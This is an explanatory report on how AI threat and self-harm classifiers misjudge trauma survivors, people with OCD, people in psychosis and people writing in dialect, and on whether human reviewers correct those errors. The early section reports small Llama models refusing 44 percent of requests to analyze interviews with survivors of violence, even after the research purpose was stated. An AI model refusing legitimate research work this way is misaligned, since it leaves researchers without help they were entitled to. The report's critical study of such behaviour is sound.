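How often people are flagged for describing painful experiences varies widely with the software. Kim, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Content Moderation in Therapy Conversations*, ran 258 counseling transcripts through three systems. OpenAI's moderation service flagged 2 percent as unsafe, Google's ShieldGemma flagged 1 percent, and Meta's Llama Guard 3 flagged 28 percent. About 90 percent of Llama Guard's flags came from a category called "Specialized Advice," which covers medical, legal and financial advice. Those flags were for counselors doing their job, and a company looking for threats could leave that category out.

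The low rates from OpenAI and Google suggest that talk of distress doesn't always set off a filter, but they don't show that the filters can tell harmful text from harmless text. OpenAI's service caught only about 9 percent of what the researchers had marked as harmful in the transcripts, and software that flags so little will rarely flag a survivor. A company under pressure to miss fewer attacks would want software that flags more. The transcripts also covered counseling in general, so most of them may have had nothing to do with violence.

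In *Can LLMs Understand the Impact of Trauma?*, Zhu, Stringfield and colleagues (2026) asked two small Llama models from Meta to list the themes in each passage of interviews with 21 Black men who had survived shootings and other violent injuries around Washington, DC. Across 118 versions of the experiment, the models refused 44 percent of requests on average. The most common stated reason was that the account was too graphic. Some refusals cited content that "promotes or glorifies violence," although the men were describing how they got hurt.

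The prompts told the models that the text came from interviews with survivors and that a researcher was analyzing it. That context should have been enough, but the models often refused anyway. They almost always refused when the text included a racial slur that the men had used without hostility, and HateCheck exposed the same fault in older classifiers. A Black survivor who writes the way these men spoke could therefore face both problems in a single message.

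These refusals came from models much smaller than the ones behind ChatGPT, and a model can refuse a story for being too graphic without classifying the person telling it as a threat. The result is evidence that stating a purpose doesn't always work, but weaker evidence of how often a large company would flag a survivor.

### Imagining revenge

A survivor who writes that she wants to watch her stepfather burn is not quoting anyone, so a classifier that recognized every quotation would still have to determine whether she means it. Many people have such thoughts, and very few act on them.

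A 2025 University of Michigan survey of more than 7,000 people found that 7.3 percent of US adults, or more than 19 million, had thought about shooting somebody at some point in their lives, according to the Center for Deployment Psychology's *By the Numbers* (2026). ScienceBlog reports that about one adult in 30, or between eight and nine million people, had seriously thought about it in the past year. Some respondents may have misread the questions, and the survey asked only about shooting, not about violence by other means such as knives or fire.

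Suppose 100,000 of the 8.5 million went on to shoot somebody within a year, which is probably an overestimate. If a classifier could read minds and flagged everyone with such thoughts, almost 99 percent of the people it flagged would shoot nobody. Real classifiers have only what people type, and those who tell a chatbot about their thoughts may be more dangerous than the rest, or they may only be lonelier.

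The groups that most often had these thoughts were also the most involved in gun violence, so a company has a reason to take the thoughts into account. But at 1 percent precision, they are a reason to look at the rest of the conversation before doing anything to the user.

Abuse survivors may think about harming others more often than other people do. The University of Cambridge describes a study that asked teenagers about 23 kinds of mistreatment, including beatings by parents, sexual harassment by peers and pressure from a partner to have sex. Teenagers who had experienced a range of these were more likely to think about killing, attacking or humiliating others. The study measured thoughts, not attacks, and it can't show that the mistreatment caused the thoughts.

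If the pattern holds for adults who use chatbots, survivors would write about violent fantasies more often than other users. A classifier could then flag survivors more often even if it understood every message and flagged such fantasies at the same rate whoever wrote them. Better training on survivors' language wouldn't remove that disparate impact. The company would have to require evidence beyond a fantasy before flagging anyone, and it would then miss some attackers who gave no other sign.

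### Asking about self-defense

A woman who is afraid of her former husband may ask whether she can legally carry a knife, where to strike a stronger man, or how long pepper spray lasts. An attacker could ask the same questions. Her questions resemble the harmless prompts in over-refusal tests, which sound dangerous when read alone, and results on OR-Bench-Hard suggest that software still misjudges many of those prompts.

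The rest of the chat may make a false flag more likely when an abuse survivor asks about a knife. If she has already named the man who beat her and written that she hates him, a classifier that adds up signs of danger will count the grievance, the named man and the knife question. A careful reader would see the beating as the reason she wants protection. Mentioning it can raise or lower the score, depending on whether the software treats it as a motive for attack or a reason for fear.

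### The same sentence in three chats

Three invented ChatGPT conversations that share a sentence can show what a classifier would have to detect. In each, a different user types, "I know when your shift ends, and tonight I'll be waiting by your car."

| | Novelist | Survivor | Person making a threat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is speaking | A character | Her former partner, in a text he sent her | The user |
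| Who is in danger | Another character | The user | A woman who left him |
| What the user asks for | A tenser version of the scene | Whether to show the text to the police | Which exit hospital staff use at night |
| What else is in the chat | Chapter numbers and earlier drafts | His previous messages, with dates | Her name, and anger that she blocked him |

Software that scored the sentence alone would give all three chats the same score. The pronouns don't help, because the same "I" and "you" appear in each. The software has to identify who is speaking to whom, and the user's request is usually the best clue. *Paved with True Intents* (2026) reports that safety classifiers improve when their training includes identifying what the user is trying to accomplish. Classifiers trained this way might easily separate these three chats.

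Someone making a real threat could add chapter numbers in a few seconds to make it look like fiction. The request is harder to disguise, because a man trying to find a particular woman needs to know which exit she really uses and when. But if he only wants help with wording, the request no longer helps distinguish him from a novelist. "Make it more frightening" could come from either, and if the chat contains nothing else, neither software nor a reviewer could tell which. A reviewer could check the account's history for months of drafts, but a novelist who joined yesterday would have none.

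The survivor's chat is difficult to handle even when the software interprets it perfectly. A man has said he will be waiting by her car tonight, so a high danger score would be correct, but treating her as the source of that danger would be a mistake. A single score can't record this difference, so the flag would also need to identify who is at risk and from whom. If the reviewer clears her, the company still holds evidence of a threat against her. It is unclear whether such a threat would meet OpenAI's standard for referrals, which covers credible risks to others. A referral might protect her, or it might put her in more danger if the man heard about it before she had somewhere safe to go.

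## Are people in a mental-health crisis mistaken for dangerous?

People in a mental-health crisis can write things that would frighten a stranger. A woman with obsessive-compulsive disorder may type that she keeps picturing herself stabbing her baby. A man who hasn't slept for four nights may write that his neighbors are putting thoughts into his head and that he has to make them stop.

A threat classifier can mistake a user's distress for danger to other people, or it can treat talk of suicide as an emergency when the user is in no immediate danger. The first mistake can bring the police, while the second is more likely to bring a worried parent or friend. No company appears to have published how often it makes either mistake, so the evidence comes mostly from psychiatry, from software that predicts suicide from medical records, and from tests of how chatbots reply.

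### Who gets told

In August 2025, OpenAI said it was not referring self-harm cases to the police. At the time, it relied on ChatGPT to respond to those users with empathy and suggest a hotline. That same week, the parents of a 16-year-old Californian who had killed himself sued the company, according to Axios' *OpenAI to safeguard ChatGPT for teens and people in crisis* (2025).

OpenAI has since begun involving more people in self-harm cases, starting with those of teenagers. In *Teen safety, freedom, and privacy* (September 2025), Altman wrote that if a user under 18 was having suicidal thoughts, the company would try to contact the parents, and would contact the authorities if it couldn't reach them and harm was imminent. OpenAI promised in *Keeping Users Safe in the Age of AI* (2025) to share only what "parents or emergency responders" need to protect the teen. On paper, the August policy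 applied to teenagers for only a few weeks.

For adults, the change came in May 2026. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) describes a feature that lets an adult name one other adult, who has a week to accept. If the software detects talk of self-harm that suggests a serious safety concern, ChatGPT warns the user that it may notify the contact and suggests ways to start a conversation with them. A small team then reviews the case, aiming to finish within an hour. If the reviewers share the concern, OpenAI sends the contact a short message that self-harm came up, without any of the chat. OpenAI acknowledges that a notice "may not always reflect exactly what someone is experiencing."

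| User and suspected danger | Who outside OpenAI may be told |
|---|---|
| Any user, imminent and credible risk to others | Police |
| Teen, signs of serious self-harm | Linked parent, possibly emergency services |
| Adult with a trusted contact, serious self-harm concern | The contact |
| Adult without a trusted contact, serious self-harm concern | Apparently nobody |

Anthropic wrote in *Protecting the well-being of our users* (2025) that when its classifier detects a possible crisis, the user sees a banner with sources of help. Other companies may do less.

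Which route a message takes depends as much on the kind of danger the software and reviewers think they see as on how serious they think it is. The sleepless man gets a helpline number if they read his message as fear, but he could get a police visit if they read "I have to make them stop" as a plan. Some people belong on both routes, such as a father who writes that he wants to die and take his children with him, so a company can't treat every suicidal user as harmless to others.

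When OpenAI isn't confident of a user's age, it applies the under-18 settings, so an adult whom the software takes for 17 might come under the teen policy on contacting the authorities. Adults placed in these settings by mistake can prove their age. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says 200+ Referrals, Adds Teen Weapons Limits* (2026) notes that OpenAI gives no figures on how often it makes this mistake.

### How many users are in crisis?

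The main estimates of how many ChatGPT users may be in crisis come from OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025). In a given week, about 0.15 percent of active users had conversations with explicit indicators of possible suicidal planning or intent, and about 0.07 percent showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. The newsletter Platformer calculated that, with more than 800 million weekly users, these shares came to 1.2 million and 560,000 people. ChatGPT had over a billion weekly users by September 2026, so if the shares haven't changed, the numbers are now about 1.5 million and 700,000. OpenAI doesn't seem to have updated its estimates.

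OpenAI warned that the conversations are so rare that small differences in how it measures them can change the result significantly, that some users fall into more than one category, and that the estimates "may change materially" as its methods improve. In a footnote, it added that it has to accept some false positives, as tests for rare diseases do.

The same problem affects the estimates. Suppose the software detects 80 percent of users with signs of psychosis and wrongly flags one healthy user in 2,000. If it flags 0.07 percent of users, about 0.05 percentage points are errors, and the true share is about 0.025 percent. If it made no false detections but missed half of the real cases, the true share would be 0.14 percent. OpenAI does not say whether it corrected for either kind of error, so the psychosis figure could plausibly be off by a factor of two or three in either direction.

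Even a correct detection of suicidal talk doesn't usually identify someone who is about to die. According to the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, about 13.2 million American adults seriously thought about suicide in 2022, 3.8 million made a plan and 1.6 million attempted it. About 49,000 people died by suicide that year, roughly one for every 270 adults who had seriously thought about it. Most of the others were suffering and many needed help, but an ambulance would have been the wrong response for most of them on most days.

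At ten minutes each, reviewing one conversation from each of the 1.2 million people OpenAI counts as possibly suicidal would take 200,000 hours a week, the work of 5,000 full-time employees. OpenAI must therefore leave most of them without human review. Even if all of the more than 200 people it referred to the police in the third quarter of 2026 had been psychotic, they would be a tiny fraction of the users with signs of psychosis. This is some evidence that such signs alone don't lead to a referral. We don't know how many of the people referred were ill and harmless because, as Rijo found, OpenAI published almost nothing about them.

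### Unwanted thoughts of harming someone

Obsessive-compulsive disorder (OCD) combines obsessions, which are unwanted thoughts or images that keep coming back, with compulsions, which are things a person does to relieve the anxiety the obsessions cause. Some people have obsessions about germs, while others have obsessions about pushing a stranger under a train or molesting a child. People with these violent or sexual thoughts are typically horrified by them and may hide the kitchen knives or avoid being alone with the baby. They are distressed because they don't want to act on the thoughts, so the thoughts are not a sign of intent.

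Milder versions are very common. *You can run but you can't hide* (Radomsky, Alcolado and colleagues, 2014) interviewed 777 university students in 13 countries, and 94 percent reported at least one unwanted intrusive thought in the previous three months. Most of these thoughts were doubts, such as whether a door was locked, rather than images of violence. But violent thoughts are common among new mothers. *Postpartum Thoughts of Infant-Related Harm and Obsessive-Compulsive Disorder* (Fairbrother, Collardeau and colleagues, 2022) followed 388 women in Canada, and close to half reported unwanted thoughts of deliberately harming their baby.

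About 3 percent of the mothers in that study said they had been physically aggressive toward the baby, and the share was no higher among those who had the thoughts. Only about ten women reported any aggression, and some may have hidden it, so there could still be a small difference. But a classifier that treated these thoughts as a sign of danger would flag nearly half of new mothers who were honest about what they were thinking, and it would find almost no additional abuse.

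Professionals often fail to recognize OCD when the obsessions are aggressive. Glazier, Calixte and colleagues (2013), in *High rates of OCD symptom misidentification by mental health professionals*, sent short case descriptions to 360 American psychologists. Overall, 38.9 percent failed to identify their case as OCD, and the rate was 31.5 percent for cases with aggressive obsessions. In *Half of obsessive-compulsive disorder cases misdiagnosed* (2015), Glazier, Swing and McGinn repeated the exercise with 208 primary care doctors, who missed 80 percent of the aggressive cases and 32.3 percent of the contamination cases. Each doctor read only one case, so each of these rates comes from perhaps 25 or 30 people, and a doctor who gave the wrong diagnosis didn't necessarily think the patient was dangerous. Still, a staff reader at an AI company may have less training than these doctors and will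 never meet the user.

Language models did better on the same kind of test. *Large language models outperform mental and medical health care professionals in identifying obsessive-compulsive disorder* (Kim, Leonte and colleagues, 2024) tested GPT-4 and other models on case descriptions from earlier surveys of professionals. GPT-4 identified OCD in every one. Current models are much stronger than GPT-4, so they can very probably recognize a textbook case.

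OCD is harder to recognize in a chat than in a case description, because a case description is written to include the symptoms that define the disorder and a frightened user may leave most of them out. Kim and colleagues also asked the models for a diagnosis, whereas a threat classifier has to judge whether somebody is in danger. A model might easily recognize OCD when asked and still give a high threat score to "I keep thinking about stabbing her" if nobody told it to distinguish obsessions from threats. There seems to be no public test of a threat classifier on text like this.

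OCD can also produce the pattern that companies look for. Many people with the disorder compulsively seek reassurance, asking again and again whether they are capable of the thing they fear, and a chatbot will keep answering. Someone might ask ChatGPT twenty times in a day whether a person who pictures hurting his daughter will do it. Software that can end chats when a user seems to be fixating on violence might well misclassify these questions as that kind of fixation.

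A misreading can also affect later conversations. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) introduced "safety summaries," short notes that a model writes about earlier signs of serious risk for ChatGPT to use in later chats. OpenAI keeps them for a limited time. In its own evaluations, they scored 4.93 out of 5 for relevance and 4.34 for factual accuracy. If a summary recorded a mother's intrusive thought as a wish to hurt her child, ChatGPT might treat her next question about infant medicine as suspicious. OpenAI found that the summaries did not noticeably worsen ordinary chats, but that test might not detect harm to the small group of users who talk about violence because they are afraid of it.

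### How much violence comes from mental illness?

Companies have some reason to take severe mental illness into account. *The Population Impact of Severe Mental Illness on Violent Crime* (Fazel and Grann, 2006) compared 98,082 people discharged from Swedish hospitals with schizophrenia or other psychoses to the rest of the population over 13 years. Among the patients, 6.6 percent had a conviction for a violent crime, compared with 1.8 percent of the general population. The researchers estimated that severe mental illness accounted for 5.2 percent of violent crime.

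*Mental Illness and Reduction of Gun Violence and Suicide* (Swanson, McGinty and colleagues, 2015) links about 4 percent of violence in the United States to severe mental illness, close to the Swedish estimate. If treatment removed all of the extra risk that comes with these illnesses, around 95 percent of violence in either country would still happen. The Swedish estimate uses convictions and the American one uses self-reports from a survey, so their agreement makes both more credible. Both include some effect of drugs, alcohol and poverty, which are more common among people with severe mental illness, so the illness itself probably accounts for less.

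The Swedish figures also allow a rough estimate of how many violent people a company would find by flagging everyone who seems psychotic. Spread evenly over 13 years, 6.6 percent comes to about one person in 10,000 in any week. Among the 560,000 ChatGPT users with possible signs of psychosis or mania, that would be about 55 people. The true number could be several times higher, since many assaults never lead to a conviction and some of these users are acutely ill. Even if it were 550, about 999 of every 1,000 flagged users would not harm anyone else that week. A delusion about a particular neighbor, together with a purchase or a journey, is a much better reason for concern than the delusion alone.

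A language model could also be prejudiced against people with mental illness. Moore, Grabb and colleagues (2025), in *Expressing stigma and inappropriate responses prevents LLMs from safely replacing mental health providers*, gave models descriptions of people with various conditions and asked questions such as how likely the person was to be violent toward others. The models showed more stigma toward schizophrenia and alcohol dependence than toward depression, and larger and newer models were not reliably better. A threat classifier makes a similar judgment about every user it scores, so this prejudice could raise the scores of users who mention their diagnosis. However, the study tested models from 2025 or earlier, and answering questions about a fictional person isn't the same as scoring a chat.

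### What suicide prediction achieves

Researchers have tried for years to predict suicide from medical records, which contain far more about a person than most chats do. *Prediction Models for Suicide Attempts and Deaths* (Belsher, Smolenski and colleagues, 2019) reviewed 17 studies of 64 models, covering more than 14 million people in five countries. Most of the models had an overall accuracy of at least 80 percent. But for deaths, most had a precision of 1 percent or less, so at least 99 of every 100 people flagged did not die by suicide in the period studied. Precision stayed very low when the paper simulated the models' performance under a range of assumptions. It is low because suicide, like the violence that threat classifiers try to predict, is rare.

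Newer methods haven't solved this. *Machine learning algorithms and their predictive accuracy for suicide and self-harm* (Spittal, Guo and colleagues, 2025) combined 53 studies based on more than 35 million medical records. Of the people whom the algorithms classed as high-risk, 6 percent later died by suicide, and fewer than 20 percent came back for treatment of self-harm. The algorithms also classed more than half of the people who later harmed or killed themselves as low-risk. The 6 percent looks better than Belsher's 1 percent, but the base rate may have been higher in the newer set of studies.

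The errors also differ by race. *Racial/Ethnic Disparities in the Performance of Prediction Models for Death by Suicide After Mental Health Visits* (Coley, Johnson and colleagues, 2021) used records of nearly 14 million outpatient visits by 1.4 million patients in seven American health systems. The patient died by suicide within 90 days of 3,143 of these visits, which were made by 768 patients. The researchers built two models, a logistic regression and a random forest (which combines many decision trees), and checked how many of the visits followed by suicide each model placed in the riskiest tenth.

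| Patients | Recall, logistic regression | Recall, random forest |
|---|---|---|
| White | 62.2% | 52.8% |
| Race or ethnicity not recorded | 27.5% | 29.3% |
| Black | 10.0% | 6.7% |

The figures for Black patients are uncertain because few of them died by suicide in these data. The 95 percent confidence interval for the 10 percent figure runs from 0 to 23 percent, but even its upper end is far below the figure for white patients. One possible reason for the gap is that the models rely on past diagnoses and prescriptions, and people with worse access to care have fewer of both on record.

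This unfairness directly affects who gets missed, but it also affects who gets wrongly flagged. If a model flags a group's visits at a normal rate but rarely picks the right ones, nearly all of that group's flags are errors. A chat classifier reads words instead of medical records, so the size of Coley's gap doesn't carry over, but the underlying risk does. People who describe despair in ways that are rare in the training data may get low scores, and the classifier's recall for them would fall without any change in the overall figure.

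Low precision is tolerable when the response asks little of the person flagged. *Risk Model–Guided Clinical Decision Support for Suicide Screening* (Walsh, Ripperger and colleagues, 2025) tested a prediction model in three neurology clinics at Vanderbilt University Medical Center. Doctors assessed the patient's suicide risk 42 percent of the time when an alert interrupted them, compared with 4 percent when the warning only appeared in the patient's chart. If the model was wrong, the patient had answered a few unnecessary questions, and seeing a helpline number on a screen is even less of a burden.

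### Crises the systems missed

The parents of the 16-year-old, Adam Raine, allege that OpenAI's software detected his distress long before he died in April 2025. According to their complaint, it flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm content, scoring 181 of them above 50 percent and 23 above 90 percent. If OpenAI had sent only the messages scoring above 90 percent to a human reviewer, 23 of his would still have qualified. If the complaint is right, the failure came after detection, as at Tumbler Ridge. OpenAI denies responsibility and says ChatGPT urged him to seek help more than 100 times.

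That case is one of several mental-health lawsuits over ChatGPT. By February 2026 a court had combined a number of them into one California proceeding, and the plaintiffs' lawyers planned to file more, according to OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026). As with violence, the lawsuits put pressure on the company to flag more conversations.

OpenAI admitted in August 2025 that its safeguards can weaken in long conversations and that its classifier sometimes let through content it should have blocked because it underestimated the severity. It said it was adjusting the thresholds. In May 2026 it said that safe responses in long conversations had improved by 50 percent in suicide and self-harm cases and by 16 percent in cases of harm to others. OpenAI did not publish the starting rates, and the tests measured ChatGPT's replies rather than whether anyone got an alert.

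The Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment*, updated in October 2026, covers more than 4,000 prompts that staff posing as teenagers sent before and after OpenAI launched a teen version of ChatGPT in August. The institute is part of the advocacy group Common Sense Media, and its funders include some AI companies whose products it tests. On more than a dozen newly linked accounts, the testers wrote explicitly about suicidal thoughts, self-harm or disordered eating, and no parent got an alert. ChatGPT also failed to point the supposed teenager to help in more than one in four of the cases that called for it. Tech Times UK's *ChatGPT's Teen Safety Test Triggered Just Two Parent Alerts Across 450 Prompts* (2026) reports the total, though not all 450 prompts necessarily warranted an alert.

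OpenAI disputes the method. A spokesman told NPR's *ChatGPT for Teens has special safeguards* (2026) that the link between a teen's account and a parent's takes several hours to activate and that the testers hadn't waited long enough. Tom Siegel, who runs the institute, replied that several accounts had been linked for longer than that and still produced no alerts. A human reviewer also has to approve each alert, and reviewers may have recognized some of the messages as tests, so the lack of alerts doesn't prove that the software missed them.

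*AI Chatbots Often Fail To Help Users in Mental-Health Crisis* (Nix, 2026) describes research in which chatbots were good at spotting distress but often didn't refer users to help. ChatGPT's trusted-contact feature works only for people who set it up, and *NPR looked for ChatGPT's new crisis feature. It's hard to find* (Chatterjee, 2026) reports that setting it up may be difficult for someone already in crisis. Some users also tell a chatbot what they tell nobody else. Sophie Rottenberg, who died at 29, had told ChatGPT about her suicidal thoughts but not her therapist, her parents or her best friend (NPR, *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT*, 2026).

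The Youth AI Safety Institute got alerts from a few accounts, all of which had weeks of conversations on sensitive topics. Its staff concluded that alerts depend on an account's history rather than on how serious a message is. If they are right, a teenager who has lived with depression or OCD for years and writes about it every evening is the most likely to set off a needless alert, while a teenager in a severe crisis who is writing to ChatGPT for the first time may not set off any.

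## Does human review correct the errors?

Human review can clear most of the harmless people a classifier flags, as it did in the invented example of 10 million conversations. Review may not help everyone equally, because reviewers may recognize a scene from a thriller more easily than a joke in an unfamiliar dialect.

No public study appears to have tested the people who review threat flags at an AI company. The closest evidence comes from studies of child-welfare staff, judges, recruiters and online volunteers, and the results are mixed.

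### What a reviewer sees and lacks

OpenAI says its reviewers look beyond the flagged exchange but have limited access to user information. It doesn't say what the limits are. Hiding a user's name and location protects privacy and may prevent some prejudice, but it also stops reviewers from looking up facts that could explain the conversation, such as that the user is a published crime novelist.

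Reviewers can't hear the user's tone of voice in a transcript. They can see dialect, but it helps only those who recognize it. Crowdworkers judged the same tweets less harshly once researchers told them the likely dialect. An excerpt can mislead even a good reviewer. In a Brazilian case, police allegedly saw only one side of a chat. When a survivor pastes in a threat from her abuser, it looks like her own to a reviewer who starts reading there.

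Reviewers may also be short of time. Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny group that cannot keep up with the disturbing content in millions of ChatGPT messages. The first thing a rushed reviewer skips will probably be the account history. That hurts people whose innocence is clear only from that history, such as a writer with a year of drafts or someone with OCD who asks the same frightened question every day.

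### How review changes a gap between groups

Suppose groups A and B each have a million harmless chats, and compare four invented cases.

| Case | Harmless flags, A and B | Share reviewers clear, A and B | Harmless chats left, A and B | Gap at the flag | Gap after review |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fair classifier, uneven review | 1,000 and 1,000 | 95% and 90% | 50 and 100 | None | 2 to 1 |
| Unfair classifier, even review | 1,000 and 2,000 | 95% and 95% | 50 and 100 | 2 to 1 | 2 to 1 |
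| Unfair classifier, review that favors A | 1,000 and 2,000 | 95% and 90% | 50 and 200 | 2 to 1 | 4 to 1 |
| Unfair classifier, review that favors B | 1,000 and 2,000 | 90% and 95% | 100 and 100 | 2 to 1 | None |

Reviewers who clear 90 percent of false positives keep 10 percent, twice the share kept by reviewers who clear 95 percent. The relative gap between groups after review is the relative gap at the flag multiplied by the ratio of the shares kept. Review still helps group B in the worst case, reducing its false positives from 2,000 to 200.

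The first two cases end with the same numbers, so someone who sees only the final bans can't tell whether the company should fix its classifier or retrain its reviewers.

### Readers who add bias

*Annotators with Attitudes* (Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues, 2021) reports two online studies of how readers' beliefs affect their judgments of online posts. In the first, 641 Americans rated how offensive and how racist the same 15 posts were. Five of the posts were in African American English and contained no swearing. In the second, 173 people rated 571 posts, with six raters for each post. Participants also answered questions about their politics and views on race.

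In the first study, people who scored higher on a scale of racist beliefs rated the dialect posts as slightly more racist. The correlation was 0.09, which accounts for less than 1 percent of the variation in ratings. Offensiveness ratings for those posts had no significant link to racist beliefs and did not differ significantly between Black and white raters. In the second study, where some of the posts contained swearing, conservative raters judged dialect posts more offensive and more racist than liberal raters did. The link between racist beliefs and offensiveness ratings fell just short of statistical significance.

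Racist beliefs mattered far more for posts that attacked Black people. Raters who held those beliefs more strongly tended to rate these posts as less racist (a correlation of −0.57). A prejudiced reviewer's larger error might therefore be to dismiss threats against Black people. The studies measured offense rather than danger, but they give little reason to expect that hiring more Black reviewers would by itself stop a company from misreading dialect.

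Experiments with song lyrics come closer to threat review, because they test whether readers take violent words literally. Carrie Fried gave people a violent verse and told some that it was rap and others that it was country. The rap label drew significantly more negative reactions, and the bias varied with age, musical taste and whether the reader had children. Dunbar, Kubrin and Scurich (2016), in *The Threatening Nature of “Rap” Music*, identify the verse as coming from "Bad Man's Blunder," a 1960 song by the folk group the Kingston Trio in which the narrator shoots a deputy. They also note that Fried reported little about her participants, whom she recruited in places like malls and coffee houses.

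Dunbar and colleagues repeated the experiment with American online workers. The effect in the last column is the gap between the rap and country groups' overall negative reactions, measured in standard deviations.

| Experiment | People analyzed | Lyrics | Effect of the rap label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 126 | "Bad Man's Blunder" | 0.37 |
| 2 | 231 | "A Boy Named Sue," sung by Johnny Cash | 0.32 |
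| 3 | 314 | "Bad Man's Blunder," with the songwriter's race stated | 0.31 |

An effect of about 0.3 is modest. If you picked one reader from each group at random, the one who thought the song was rap would react more negatively about 59 times in 100, compared with 50 if the label made no difference. When asked whether the lyrics were threatening, readers in the first experiment gave average ratings of 4.2 for rap and 3.2 for country on a nine-point scale.

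The rap label also made readers in the first two experiments more likely to think that the lyrics described the writer's own life. A reviewer who mistakes a novelist's fiction for autobiography makes the same error. The third experiment did not find this effect. In that experiment, the country label made no difference compared with no label, so readers were penalizing rap rather than excusing country. Stating that the songwriter was Black or white had no effect either. Reviewers who judge rap more harshly could still burden Black users more, even without thinking about race, because more Black users probably write rap.

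Readers may also extend their judgment of a song to the person who wrote it or likes it. Dunbar and colleagues describe a 1999 experiment by Fischoff in which people who read an 18-year-old's violent lyrics thought him more capable of murder. PsyPost's *People judge rap music fans as more capable of murder* reports that participants said they gave more weight to the lyrics of a student's favorite song than to an accusation that he had killed someone.

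These participants were paid a small fee to read a few lines, while a trained reviewer has a conversation and written criteria. But Dunbar and colleagues cite research showing that people rely on stereotypes most when they have little information, so a reviewer with two minutes and an excerpt may not be in a much better position.

### How Allegheny County's staff narrowed a gap

Child-welfare staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, provide the best evidence that reviewers can remove bias. When someone reports possible abuse or neglect, software scores the family from 1 to 20. The version in use from 2016 to 2018 drew on records of earlier child-welfare cases, crime, public mental-health care and public assistance. It predicted whether someone would report the child again or the child would enter foster care within two years. A caseworker recommends whether to investigate, and a supervisor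 decides. They can disagree with the score, although the highest scores make investigation the default.

*How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (Cheng, Stapleton et al., 2022) compared the staff's decisions with those the software would have made alone. The software alone would have investigated Black children at a rate 20 percentage points higher than white children, while the gap in the staff's decisions was 9 points. The county then supplied corrected data, and *Extended Analysis of "How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions"* (Stapleton, Cheng et al., 2022) repeated the analysis with them.

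| Who decided | Black children investigated | White children investigated | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff, before the software | 50.5% | 42.7% | 7.8 points |
| Software alone (hypothetical) | 67.9% | 50.0% | 17.9 points |
| Staff with the software | 50.2% | 43.1% | 7.1 points |

The main finding held up, but the first row changes its meaning somewhat. Staff had about the same gap as before the software was introduced, so they mostly kept the software's disparity out of their decisions rather than reducing their own. The figures also cover all the children in these cases, including those in real danger, so they are not false-positive rates. It is also unclear whether the staff or the software was more accurate. The software was 4.5 points more accurate than the staff in the first analysis and 2 points less accurate in the second.

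Cheng and colleagues watched the staff work and interviewed them to find out why the gap shrank. The staff had information that the software lacked, including what the caller had alleged. In one case the software gave a family the maximum score of 20, apparently because of many earlier reports and more than 50 uses of public mental-health services. The caseworker wanted to close the case because the child was already in custody and investigating the home would achieve nothing.

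Staff also believed the software scored families too high if they used public services, which leave records, and too low if they paid for private care. One worker ignored a parent's prison term from ten years earlier because it had "nothing to do with what's going on today," according to a summary by the research lab GroupLens (2022). Black families tend to have more of these records, so discounting them narrowed the racial gap, a result one supervisor called "not the intention, just the outcome." But five caseworkers said they deliberately took into account racial bias in who gets reported.

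At least two people handled each case, and they often asked colleagues when they were unsure. Cheng and colleagues suspect that this evened out individual prejudices, but they couldn't test it.

Letting people overrule software doesn't guarantee this result. Cheng and colleagues cite a study of bail hearings in which judges overruled a risk score in ways that left a wider racial gap than either the score alone or the judges' earlier decisions. This apparently didn't happen in Allegheny, where an earlier study, *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020), found no sign that staff were more willing to follow the software for one race than for the other.

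Software can also correct human errors. In *Better Together?* (2025), a field experiment in child protection, giving workers a risk score reduced the racial disparity in investigations of low-risk children. *Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (2026) found that recruiters got the fairest sets of candidates by combining their own searches with software recommendations. On a scale where higher is fairer to both genders, software recommendations scored at most 0.699, the candidates recruiters chose from them scored 0.791, and recruiters' own searches scored 0.813.

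Allegheny's staff could read the allegation, which their software did not use. A chat reviewer may lack this advantage, because a threat classifier has usually processed the same text that the reviewer reads. The reviewer can improve on the classifier's judgment by seeing more of the account, knowing the dialect or genre, or asking a colleague who does. Without any of these, the reviewer is making a second guess from the same evidence.

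### Trusting the flag

Automation bias is undue trust in a machine's output, even when other evidence contradicts it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a randomized experiment in which 2,784 people did a labeling task with AI suggestions. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion when doing so took extra effort, or when they viewed AI more favorably. A company could cause this error by letting reviewers confirm a flag with one click but requiring a written explanation to dismiss it.

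Experts seem less prone to automation bias. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that didn't. Many of the nine used online workers on questions they had no stake in, such as whether a criminal would reoffend. Studies of experts working in their own field found much weaker effects or none. Chat reviewers fall in between, since reading flags is their job but few can learn whether they were right.

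Reviewers may also be inclined the other way, toward dismissing flags. If fewer than one flag in a hundred is a real threat, a reviewer who has already dismissed 60 chats that day may dismiss the next one out of habit. The chats that get more attention will be the ones that look strange, perhaps because of unfamiliar slang or a graphic account of a rape. Nobody has shown this for threat review, but *Power Echoes* (2026) summarizes research in which heavy workloads dulled moderators' attention and made them fixate on some kinds of content while missing others.

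### Can a human reader excuse a bad classifier?

Green (2021), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, argues that relying on human reviewers can do harm. He examined 41 laws, guidelines and other policy documents that call for people to oversee government software. He concludes that most research suggests people can't oversee it reliably, and that they follow its bad advice and overrule its good advice. Police in London, for example, thought that matches from a live facial-recognition system were correct three times as often as they were.

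Green's second objection is that if oversight doesn't work, requiring it makes flawed software look safe enough to use and shifts the blame from the officials who chose the software to the staff who operate it. In 2016 Wisconsin's Supreme Court let judges use a risk score called COMPAS in sentencing, partly because they could overrule it. Green thinks agencies should fix or stop using software that often needs overruling. He wants agencies to justify software in writing, with evidence that the proposed oversight works, and to get public approval before they use it.

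Green was writing about governments, but the objection fits AI companies well. OpenAI says people review flags because software may miss intent. It could give that answer to almost any complaint about dialect or fiction without showing that its reviewers catch those errors. If a referral goes badly wrong, the blame may fall on a reviewer who had no say over the flagging threshold.

One reply is that dropping review would be far worse, since every harmless person flagged could then face a ban or a police visit. Green also opposes abandoning oversight, so this reply rebuts only a cruder version of his argument.
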